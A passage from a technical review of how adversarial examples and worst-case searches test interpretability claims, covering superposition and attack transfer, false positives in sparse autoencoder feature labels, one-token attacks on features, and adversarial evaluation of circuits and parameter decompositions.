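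The account also explains when an attack on one network works on another. The formula depends only on the overlaps between directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks.

To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied which classes tended to be active together in the training data. When the classes were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When pairs of classes were correlated, 33% did. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbors were often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

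### What superposition explains and what it leaves out

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. "Sufficient" here means that superposition can create vulnerability without any other cause, though it doesn't always do so. Suppose three classes, again with one input number each, share two dimensions, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. Every pair of directions has an overlap of −0.5, so the score for class c is 1.5 times its own input minus half the sum of all three. The subtracted part is the same for every class, so the class with the largest input always gets the highest score and no attack can succeed. The amount of interference matters less here than whether it changes some scores more than others.

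The researchers trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, on real images and inserted a narrow layer before the final one. They used the last layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores for all the other classes. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

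They then measured how well the predicted side effects correlated with those of actual attacks, excluding the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

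Geometry alone may account for part of this trend, because an attack has to favor the target over the source. A random direction that does so has an average cosine with the predicted direction of about 0.64 in two dimensions and about 0.26 in ten. Stevinson and colleagues report correlations rather than cosines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the right baseline is well above zero, especially for the narrowest layers.

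A similar pattern appeared without an inserted layer. With stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Interference in the last layer also seems to explain only a minority of the vulnerability. A related experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a classifier with a two-dimensional bottleneck to one with a ten-dimensional bottleneck, which gave every class its own dimension. Under attacks that changed pixels by at most 0.01, the first kept 62% of its normal accuracy and the second kept 82%. With changes of up to 0.05, they kept 5% and 11%. Most of the larger attacks succeeded even when every class had its own dimension, so other causes must lie elsewhere in the network.

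Superposition in earlier layers is a plausible candidate. Gorton and Lewis note that an adversary can exploit it at each layer and pass the unwanted activations on to the next. Predicting attacks there would be harder because the feature directions would have to come from a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, so they would depend partly on data.

A preliminary test by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that this could work. They took adversarial images that a large vision model misclassified and replaced the model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% at three of the layers tested and reached only 11% at the last. The autoencoders therefore preserved most of what made the attacks succeed, even though they had been trained on ordinary images.

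### An attack on an addition algorithm

A network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113 shows why adversarial examples don't require superposition. Earlier work had established that the network converts each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combines them with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and picks the answer on which the frequencies agree. Stevinson and colleagues found about seven such frequencies. The features for these frequencies are perpendicular, so an attack can't exploit interference between them.

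The network is still vulnerable to small changes in its input. It normally receives the number a as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who can change every entry slightly can distort the sines and cosines that the network uses. Distorting one frequency isn't enough because the others still support the right answer, so an effective attack has to distort several at once. It should therefore be a combination of waves at the network's own frequencies.

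The researchers built such an attack by hand for the sum 0 + 0. It changed the answer once its total length reached 0.22, compared with 0.17 for attacks found by gradient search. A change to a single entry had to reach 0.97, and random noise had to be much larger still. The gradient-search attacks were made up of the same frequencies as the handmade one.

The network was then retrained with a method that proves robustness to changes within a set limit. This raised provable accuracy under changes of up to 0.002 per entry from 0% to 96%. Larger attacks still succeeded, using the same frequencies as before.

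### Where the criterion fails

People can fool a neural network without understanding it. Gradient search requires only the weights, a score and some computing time, and it works on most undefended image classifiers. Anyone could run a search, make up an explanation for the result and then present the result as confirmation. Repeated guessing can also succeed. If one in twenty objects caused a particular wrong answer when pasted into a picture, someone who tried ten objects would have a 40% chance of at least one success.

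An attack derived honestly from an explanation may still succeed for a different reason. Suppose someone predicts that "a traffic light will turn this bee into a fly" because the classifier responds to colored circles. A traffic light also contains bright spots on a dark background, and if the classifier actually responds to those, the prediction comes true even though the explanation is wrong. Testing dull colored balls and bright white squares would distinguish the two explanations, because each has only one of the two features.

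Understanding a mechanism doesn't always let a researcher break it, either. The network with as many dimensions as classes compares the totals correctly, so any change that alters its answer also alters the right answer, and even a researcher who understood it perfectly could not design a failure. Under the criterion, this would count as evidence against the researcher's understanding, even though the correct prediction is that no attack will work.

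The criterion is more useful if it requires a correct prediction instead of a successful attack, and if it adds three conditions. The researcher must commit to the prediction before running the network on the input, and report every attempt. The prediction must be specific, naming the wrong answer and ideally the component that causes it, since "this will confuse the network" is true of many inputs. And the input must do better than inputs that someone could have built without the explanation.

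That last condition calls for two kinds of baseline. A *permuted* baseline scrambles the part the explanation specifies and keeps everything else, for example by using the weights for the wrong pair of classes to compute an attack of the same size. A *mechanism-blind* baseline gives the same number of attempts to a person or program without access to the explanation. The explanation needn't also beat gradient search, because a good optimizer should find the worst input, but coming close shows that the explanation covers most of what can go wrong.

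By this standard, the traffic light example is promising but incomplete evidence. The researchers predicted a specific wrong answer, "fly", out of 1,000 possible classes, and chose the traffic light because of their hypothesis. But they selected the most striking images, which makes the effect look larger than it is on average. They also didn't compare the traffic light with randomly chosen objects of the same size. That comparison matters because bees and flies look alike, so anything that makes a bee harder to recognize might push the answer toward "fly".

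The attack on the addition network does better. Its form follows from the algorithm, it specifies which frequencies to disturb, and it needs a change only about 30% larger than the one gradient search found. The two baselines that ignore the mechanism, the single-entry attack and random noise, are much weaker. A permuted baseline would use waves of the same size at frequencies the network ignores, which should have almost no effect if the explanation is right. The comparison of attack sizes also covers just one of the 12,769 possible sums.

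### Predicted and unpredicted failures

An input counts against a claim when the network's answer differs from that of the claim's simplified model, even if the network's answer is correct. If both give the same wrong answer, the claim has passed a test even though the network failed at its task.

| | The claim implies a wrong answer | The claim implies the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives the wrong answer | Supports the claim, if the wrong answers match | Counts against the claim |
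| The network gives the right answer | Counts against the claim | Supports the claim, usually weakly |

The model's failure on prompts that repeat both names supports the claim that the circuit suppresses a name that has appeared twice, because that mechanism should work poorly when both names are repeated. The same failure refutes the claim that the circuit identifies who receives the drink, since the recipient is still just as clear to a reader. Most people who watched the model answer ordinary prompts would say something closer to the second claim.

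In the acronym case, the failures count against the claim that head 10.10 simply copies the capital letter of the third word. If it did, it would push toward A when that word starts with A, but it pushes toward Q instead. The description is therefore false as a claim about every single-token noun. It may still be accurate for most words, and García-Carrasco and colleagues offered it as a basic account, not a universal rule.

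Researchers can use an unpredicted failure to form a better claim, but they need new inputs to test it. They might read from the head's weights why it favors Q, list other words that should have the same effect, and run the model on those words and on similar words that should not have it.

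## Inputs that activate a labelled feature without the labelled concept

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that image classifiers assign to a familiar class with near certainty. They used an evolutionary search to raise the classifier's confidence. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the search reached 99.99% confidence for every digit within 50 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits.

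The same search did less well on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 22%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. A search restricted to regular geometric patterns did better, with a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. These patterned images often contained a visual element typical of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Many images repeated one element, and removing some copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The class outputs seem to depend more on the parts than on how those parts are arranged.

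Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier to recognize such images as an extra class. Even after many rounds of retraining, a new search found images that fooled the classifier.

These results concern a classifier's outputs, whose labels come from the training data. For example, the output trained on lions is meant to detect lions. Researchers have to guess the label of a feature inside the network, so when such a feature activates on static, the feature could be responding in error or the label could be wrong.

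### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is an input that activates a feature although the labeled concept is absent. It refutes the claim that the feature is active only when the concept is present. The claim that the feature is active whenever the concept is present is refuted by a *false negative*, an input that contains the concept but doesn't activate the feature. For example, curves that fail to activate a unit don't refute the claim that the unit activates only when a curve is present.

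Some labels describe a feature's effects instead of the inputs that activate it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes a way to read, from the weights alone, which tokens a feature makes more likely. A false positive doesn't refute such a label, because the label describes what happens once the feature is active.

False negatives can occur without any optimization. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia, a public site that collects feature labels, describes as responding to web development instructions. Text written to match that description doesn't activate the feature at all, because the feature responds to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature has a label that mentions third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, a narrower label fixes the mismatch.

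Sparse autoencoder training also causes some false negatives. It rewards few active features, so a feature for "math" may stay off when a more specific feature for "algebra" activates. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats this *feature absorption* as a special case of poor sensitivity. An accurate label for the math feature would be something like "math, except algebra".

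### How superposition creates false positives

Stevinson and colleagues write the measured value of a feature j in superposition as

*vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)*

where h is the layer's activations, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction (with length 1), and the sum runs over all the other features. If feature j is absent, aⱼ is 0 and everything that remains is interference.

Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and 100,000 features that point in random directions. The cosine between two features averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. If K randomly chosen features are active at strength 1, their contributions to an absent feature's reading partly cancel, and the total has a mean of 0 and a variance of K/768. This agrees with the general result in *The Ball and the Box* (2026). With 20 active features the standard deviation is 0.16, so an absent feature reaches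 1 only if the total is more than six standard deviations above its mean. The chance that this happens to any of the 100,000 features is about 3 in 100,000.

The chance that a given absent feature reaches 1 grows only slowly with the number of active features. It is about 2.5% with 200 random features active, and a total of 1 is not typical until 768 are active.

Choosing features by their overlap with the target works far better. Features with positive overlap average 0.029, so about 35 of them are enough to reach a total of 1. The seven features with the highest overlap out of all 100,000 range from about 0.16 down to 0.14 and total about 1.01.

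| Features active at strength 1 | Number that brings an absent feature to about 1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 768 for a typical total of this size |
| Random, but with positive overlap | 35 |
| Best of 100,000 | 7 |

The seven features with the most negative overlaps would cancel a feature that is present, which gives a false negative.

The number seven depends on the assumptions. Real features usually have to pass a threshold, and if a bias subtracts 0.5 from the measured value, it takes about 11 features to reach 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that biases that suppress interference also shrink real activations. Wider layers have smaller overlaps, so the number is about 16 with 3,584 dimensions and 131,072 features. The calculation also assumes that some input activates exactly the chosen features at full strength, but there may be no such input.

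The assumption that feature directions are random is the most doubtful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that networks can arrange correlated features so that their interference reinforces the signal. The features that overlap most with "shark" might then be "fin" and "sea" rather than seven unrelated features. Fewer features would be enough to activate "shark" without a shark, but these false positives would be less surprising because fins and sea often appear with sharks.

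### The evidence from adversarial examples

Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence that adversarial examples work through this kind of interference. One is a theoretical argument that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples. For instance, adversarial changes could look like noise because they activate many features that share only their overlap with the target. This is the weakest of the four because the facts it explains were already known.

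As a second line of evidence, they trained 30 toy models to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature is present. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks computed directly from the weights. But vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, presumably because activating one member of a pair pushes the other below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero.

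In the third experiment, toy models trained on adversarial inputs had less superposition than ordinary ones, with about half the average interference. They also resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The fourth line of evidence comes from versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For a given number of active features, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether doing so would change its robustness.

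Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features active in the last stage of ResNet18. Ordinary images activated an average of 126, while images altered by projected gradient search activated 351. A person would see the same objects in both, so if the features had labels that were accurate on ordinary photographs, many of the extra activations would be false positives. However, Gorton and Lewis did not check labels, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations, whatever caused them.

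Later results are mixed. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reproduced the toy-model effect and traced it to robust models representing fewer features. On data with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak ones. But the attacks were at least five times as large as a weak feature's typical value, so the model was almost certain to drop those features.

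Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They used the activations of a sparse autoencoder to estimate the effective number of features in a layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training cut this number by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Across their experiments, adversarial training tended to raise the number when the task was easy for the network's size and lower it when the task was hard.

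This may not contradict the ResNet18 result, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and is a much harder task for a network of that kind. But it is evidence against the view that robustness always requires less superposition. The interference calculation doesn't depend on settling this question, because overlapping directions make false positives possible even if most adversarial examples have some other cause.

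### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much a single token can change the features that are active on a sentence. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with sparse autoencoders of up to about 131,000 features.

Each of their four datasets supplied pairs of unrelated sentences:

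- harmful and harmless requests
- business and sports headlines
- positive and negative movie reviews
- sentences about art or the humanities and about science or technology

For each combination of dataset, model and autoencoder, the experiments used 200 pairs of sentences whose strongest features overlapped by less than 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma). The words "The previous sentence is about" were added to each sentence, and the features were measured at the end. A version of greedy coordinate search was then used to look for the most damaging token at each position and the most damaging token to add after the sentence. The reported figures average over all positions, so an attacker who used only the best position would do better.

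Inputs chosen only to disturb the features reduced the overlap with the original sentence's strongest features to roughly 20 to 30%. Changing one token to imitate an unrelated sentence nearly doubled the overlap with that sentence. In one example, changing "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" raised the overlap with a headline about the runner El Guerrouj from 27% to 61%.

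Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the selected features, and with about 90% when they tried to switch them off. Replacing "bounce" with "estate" in the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" raised one feature's rank from 9,715th to ninth.

The attacks consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active on a sentence. Many of these are probably *dead* features, which no input activates, according to Li and colleagues. For the tests that used a second sentence, Li and colleagues selected features that were active on one sentence of the pair and not on the other, so each feature was already known to be able to switch. The 60% success rate is therefore not an estimate for all the features in an autoencoder.

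Synonyms had a much smaller effect than the attacks. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. None of these swaps switched any selected feature on or off. The overlap with the original sentence's strongest features still fell to between 66 and 73%, so the 20 to 30% overlap under attack should be compared with about 70% rather than 100%. The synonym results are averages over 50 attempts, while the attack results are the best a search could find, so some unusual synonym might still switch a feature.

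The clearest false negative involves a feature that activates on words like "hurled", "fled" and "fell". One of the sentences that activated it most described a man who was stabbed several times and hurled a radio against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the feature from activating on "hurled", which was still in the sentence. If the feature is labelled as active on "hurled", this input is a counterexample. Li and colleagues present it as an illustration of a successful attack, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

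### Whether the label, the autoencoder or the network is at fault

An inserted token can add the labelled concept to the input, which makes the activation correct. Many of the tokens the search inserted are names from computer code. In "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", it replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, so a programming feature would be correct to activate. The "estate" example has a similar problem, because the feature it activated also responds to a headline about baseball team owners who want a ballpark deal. If that feature represents property, "estate" is a true positive. Li and colleagues don't report the feature's label, so we can't tell whether it is.

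New features can also displace old ones. Suppose a sentence has 50 active features and the inserted token adds 40 stronger ones. The top 50 then include only 10 of the originals, so the overlap falls to 20% even if every original feature is as active as before. The drop in overlap therefore does not measure the number of false negatives. The tests on individual features avoid this problem for the Gemma autoencoders. In the Llama autoencoder, only a fixed number of features can be active at once, so stronger new features do deactivate others.

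Another weakness is that Li and colleagues measure change in meaning by counting changed tokens. They assume that the distance in meaning always lies between two fixed multiples of the number of edits. But changing "guilty" to "innocent" takes one edit and reverses a verdict, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning. Multiples loose enough to cover both cases would put almost no limit on how much a one-token edit can change the meaning. A search restricted to synonyms or paraphrases would avoid the assumption, and if the set of variants is small enough, a bound may be provable for all of them.

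The fault could also lie in the network rather than the autoencoder. To check this, Li and colleagues trained one *linear probe* for each dataset. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept, such as whether a request is harmful, from the network's activations. Altering the sentences raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by 2.3 points or less in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

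So the network usually still represented the broad topic of the sentence, which is good evidence that the attacks don't disrupt all of its representations. But a feature's activation is calculated from the network's activations, so an attack that changes the feature must change them too. A probe for "harmful" can't detect whether the network has stopped representing a narrower topic, such as cyberstalking, or started representing computer code.

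A better test would train a probe on the concept named in the altered feature's label. In the "hurled" example, the probe might detect sudden movement and be applied at the word "hurled". If the probe still detects movement after the swap, the network kept the information and the autoencoder failed to capture it. If the probe fails too, the strange word probably changed the network's own representation.

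### Searching for counterexamples to the label

Li and colleagues mostly looked for changes in activation, regardless of what the features meant. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started from a label and looked for inputs that contradict it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the top 100 features that were more active on worked reasoning than on ordinary web text. Earlier researchers had treated such features as "reasoning features".

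Ma and colleagues first inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, counting effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23 to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples for 248 of the features that tokens alone didn't activate. It guessed what each feature detects, wrote text that fits the guess but involves no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning text to avoid the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it pushed the feature above half of its highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three of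 each.

None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not the text contained any reasoning. The label "reasoning" therefore described the features' average behavior fairly well but is false as a universal claim about them. The test is strict, and it relies on Gemini to classify text as reasoning or not. The result would be easier to interpret alongside results for features with undisputed labels, because a determined search might find three false positives for those too.

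These errors have a different cause from interference. A feature that detects "Let's break down" responds consistently to a simple cue, and a better label would describe that cue. Ma and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders favor such cues because the penalty on activations removes anything weak, including content spread thinly over many directions, but leaves a cue concentrated in one direction. In their simplified model, if the cue and the varied content each have a size of 1 and the penalty weight is 0.2, the autoencoder keeps 81% of the cue's energy (its squared size) but at most 0.3% of the energy of content spread over 900 directions.

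If seven unrelated features together activate an eighth, no short label will describe that combination. A language model is unlikely to propose it, because it searches for patterns it can describe. Gradient-guided token search can find such a combination more easily, but it may produce text in which nobody can tell whether the concept is present. Token search could instead be used to find inputs with high activation, and a language model could then check them for the concept.

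*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an automated labeling workflow in which an agent writes 24 test cases for each feature by default, some of them adversarial. The target accuracy is 80%, so a label can fail four cases and still pass. If six of the cases are adversarial, all four failures could be among them, although the workflow also records accuracy for each category. An 80% target suits a description of typical behavior but not a claim about all inputs.

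The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that a description that predicts one feature's activations can also fit unrelated features. It recommends checking that a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbors.

### Labels that come from weights

Weight-derived labels can fail in the same ways as the labels studied by Li and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, but those studies' success rates don't apply to them, because both groups chose their features by their activations on text. In their WeightLens method, Golimblevskaia and colleagues assume that a token with strong weights to a feature, if it truly reflects what the feature does, should activate the feature in any context, and also without context. An input like the "hurled" example would refute this universal claim. Their check runs the model on each proposed token. A stricter check would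 search for a context in which the token fails to activate the feature.

Interference weights are another source of wrong labels. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that they remain even after researchers find features that are not in superposition. A label based on the largest weights can therefore include a token whose connection to the feature serves no purpose. The token may well activate the feature slightly, so the label passes a simple test even though it gives the wrong idea of what the feature is for.

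A researcher can use the weights to predict false positives before running the network. A sparse autoencoder activates feature j when eⱼ·h passes a threshold, where eⱼ is that feature's row of encoder weights. Every other active feature i adds roughly its own decoder direction dᵢ to h, in proportion to its strength, so its effect on eⱼ·h depends on the overlap eⱼ·dᵢ. The researcher calculates this overlap for all the other features, picks the features with the largest overlaps, writes an input that contains their concepts but not the label's, and predicts that feature j will activate. Inputs that combine the same number of randomly chosen concepts provide a baseline.

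The prediction can fail even if the arithmetic is right. There may be no text that activates all the chosen features at the same token, or earlier layers may process the combination differently from its parts. In either case, adding the directions to the activations by hand would still switch feature j on, but refuting a claim about the network's inputs requires an actual input that produces those activations.

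## Worst-case comparison of a simplified model with the full network

A proposed circuit is a claim that certain parts of the network do a job and that the rest don't matter for it, which is broader than a label for a single feature. One can test this claim by searching for an input on which the circuit and the full network disagree, or by keeping the input fixed and searching for values of the supposedly unimportant parts that disrupt the job.

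### Attacking the input and attacking the ablation

Multiply each supposedly unimportant part i by a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and write f(x, r) for the output on input x. If every rᵢ is 1, this is the full network. If every rᵢ is 0, it is the simplified model. With D as the measure of how far two outputs differ, an *input search* looks for

*the largest D(f(x, 1), f(x, 0)) over all x in the domain*

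and an *ablation search* takes x from a dataset and looks for

*the largest D(f(x, 1), f(x, r)) over all r*

The r that an ablation search finds is an adversarial ablation. On any given input, it does at least as much damage as removing everything, because the search can also set every rᵢ to 0.

Testing parts only by removing them together can be much more misleading when their effects cancel. Suppose someone claims that the last two terms are unimportant in the earlier three-input bilinear layer, which computes 4x₁² + x₂² − 0.5x₃². On the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), the three terms are about 1, 0.25 and −0.25, so the output is about 1. Removing both small terms leaves the output almost unchanged, so the claim seems to hold. But both terms affect the output, since removing only the last gives 1.25 and removing only the middle one gives about 0.75.

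An input search would also expose the problem, since the input (0, 1, 0) activates the middle term without the one that opposes it. But if the two terms balanced on every input in the domain, only an ablation search could reveal them. That result would refute the claim "the last two terms are idle" but not the claim "the output is 4x₁²", which would be true on that domain.

### Three circuits and a million pairs each

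An early worst-case comparison of this kind comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They took three circuits that other researchers had found by running models on task data:

- the GPT-2 Small circuit for indirect objects, which completes "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name
- a circuit in a four-layer model that writes documentation for Python functions (a "docstring") and has to name the next parameter
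- a GPT-2 Small circuit that completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a larger two-digit number

They removed everything outside the circuit by *resample ablation*, which replaces a part's values with the ones it computes on a different prompt. For each task they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, and ran every prompt with every replacement. The violation score was the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

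They also repeated the test with matched replacements, which resemble the original prompt more closely. In the indirect-object task, for example, a matched replacement keeps the place and the object and changes only the names.

| Task | Mean, any replacement | Maximum, any replacement | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
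| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the full model gives the right name a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%. At a divergence of 5.15 the circuit's probability is 0.6%, and at 14.64 it is less than one in two million.

With unmatched replacements, the indirect-object circuit approximates the full network poorly even on average. With matched replacements, the typical mismatch is modest, but the mismatch for the worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The matched results therefore better illustrate why an average is not enough to detect large failures.

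The researchers who found the circuits had tested them with matched replacements, so a defender could say that unmatched ones are an unfair test because the claim never covered them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit doesn't mention the place or the object, so scrambling that information should do no harm if the explanation is complete. This argument seems right for the explanation in words, but less so for the circuit as a list of connections.

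Many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects, such as Justin giving Erica a kiss. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts but become active in romantic contexts. The ten worst unmatched pairs support this only weakly. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six repeat one sentence about Erica and Justin, and in the worst pair Sean gives Tiffany a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman and the replacement prompt contains only typically male names, so the circuit could just as well be missing something about gender.

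The matched pairs fit the romantic explanation better. Eight of the ten worst involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are three of the eight objects in the dataset, and the gender pattern is gone. In all ten, the circuit's top answer is the giver, the name the circuit supposedly suppresses.

Seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs for the docstring circuit share one replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit's answer is usually "file". Parts of the model outside the circuit therefore evidently carry information about parameter names. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases. Most of those cases have a late year such as 1694 in the original prompt, which leaves few valid answers, and a year ending in 01 in the replacement prompt, which makes nearly all answers valid.

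Despite the title of their paper, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled their prompts rather than optimizing them. The true maximum could be higher, even within these rigid templates, and their formula for choosing a sample size bounds high percentiles rather than the maximum. Since the circuits came from data, the figures don't measure how often claims read from weights would fail. The procedure can still be used to test such claims, because it needs only a list of the parts that should be unimportant if the claim is true.

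### The verdict depends on how one removes a part

Researchers can replace a part's values with zero, with its average, or with its values on another prompt, and the choice can change which circuit looks best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) made equally large variants of known circuits and found that the usual agreement scores were often no higher for the variants that reproduced the model's behavior better. On the indirect-object task, one kind of misranking was much more frequent with average values (33.9%) than with zeros (3.9%).

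The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Most studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part they select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this can make a circuit look better than it is, because the circuit may rely on connections that were not identified as part of it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept only the identified connections, which is a stricter test.

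### Adversarial parameter decomposition

One way to avoid choosing replacement values is to scale down weights and let the activations change as a result. Bushnaq and colleagues do this in the decomposition mentioned earlier, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. The interpretability company Goodfire published it in May 2026. They decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition excludes the token embeddings, so it covers about 28 million of those parameters.

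The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of *rank-one* pieces and a remainder Δ:

*W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ*

Each piece has a reading direction V and a writing direction U. It computes the number V·h from the activations h and outputs U multiplied by that number. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition. Only about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces ever have a noticeable effect.

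For each piece at each position in a text, a second network estimates a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1. The piece's actual strength is then a *mask*

*m = g + (1 − g)·r*

where r is again a number between 0 and 1 that an attacker may choose. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength at all, and one with g = 0.4 can fall no lower than 0.4. The remainder always has g = 0, so the attacker can remove it too.

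The importance network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. It takes the model's activations over the whole text as input, including those for later words. Training on text shapes both the pieces and the importance estimates, so the results below don't carry over directly to claims read purely from weights.

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together to keep five quantities low:

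- the KL divergence from the original model under the most damaging r that an attack can find
- the same divergence under random r
- the sum of all the importances, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training and so increasingly favors exact zeros
- an extra penalty on pieces that matter often, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one piece
- the size of the remainder

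The top item on this list is the *adversarial loss*. The attack uses projected gradient ascent on r. The predecessor method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), required the same robustness to every combination of removals but checked it only with random r.

Random checks can badly underestimate the worst case. With the two cancelling terms above, the output changes by 0.25 times the difference between their r values. This change averages about 0.08 for random values but reaches 0.25 at worst, which is three times as large. With thousands of parts the gap can be far larger, because the effects of random removals almost never all push the output in the same direction.

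A full attack at every training step would take too much compute, so Bushnaq and colleagues keep the attacker's values from one batch of text to the next and update them three times per batch. Training might shape the decomposition so that this long-running attack gets stuck at a local maximum. For evaluation, they therefore start a new attack on each batch and give it more steps.

### How far the attack gets

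The evaluation used 128 texts of 512 tokens. With random masks, the model's average prediction loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.84. Optimized masks do far more damage:

| Attack | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.83 |
| 40 steps | 1.35 |
| 80 steps | 3.84 |
| 160 steps | 25.3 |
| 320 steps | 40.2 |
| For scale: all weight matrices set to zero | 67.2 |

The divergence grows more than sixfold between 80 and 160 steps. Stopping at 20 steps would have made the decomposition look far better. The values are still rising at 320 steps, so the worst case is probably higher than 40.2. The decomposition is false at any reasonable tolerance if it is taken to mean that the pieces rated unimportant can be removed in any combination.

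Even a weak attack can be informative. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of the model's pieces that still gives this answer with every other piece turned off, and found a set of six. These form two pathways. One carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow.

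The probability of "her" is 0.895 with only these six pieces and 0.969 with the other pieces at random strengths. It falls below 0.0005 after a four-step attack on the other pieces. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress the many pathways that favor other words. When Bushnaq and colleagues included attacks in the selection, they got 150 pieces, and the probability under attack with those pieces was 0.443.

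The six-piece circuit also favored "her" more strongly than the full model did. This would help its score on a test that measures how often circuits give the right answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead compares a circuit's answers with the model's, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

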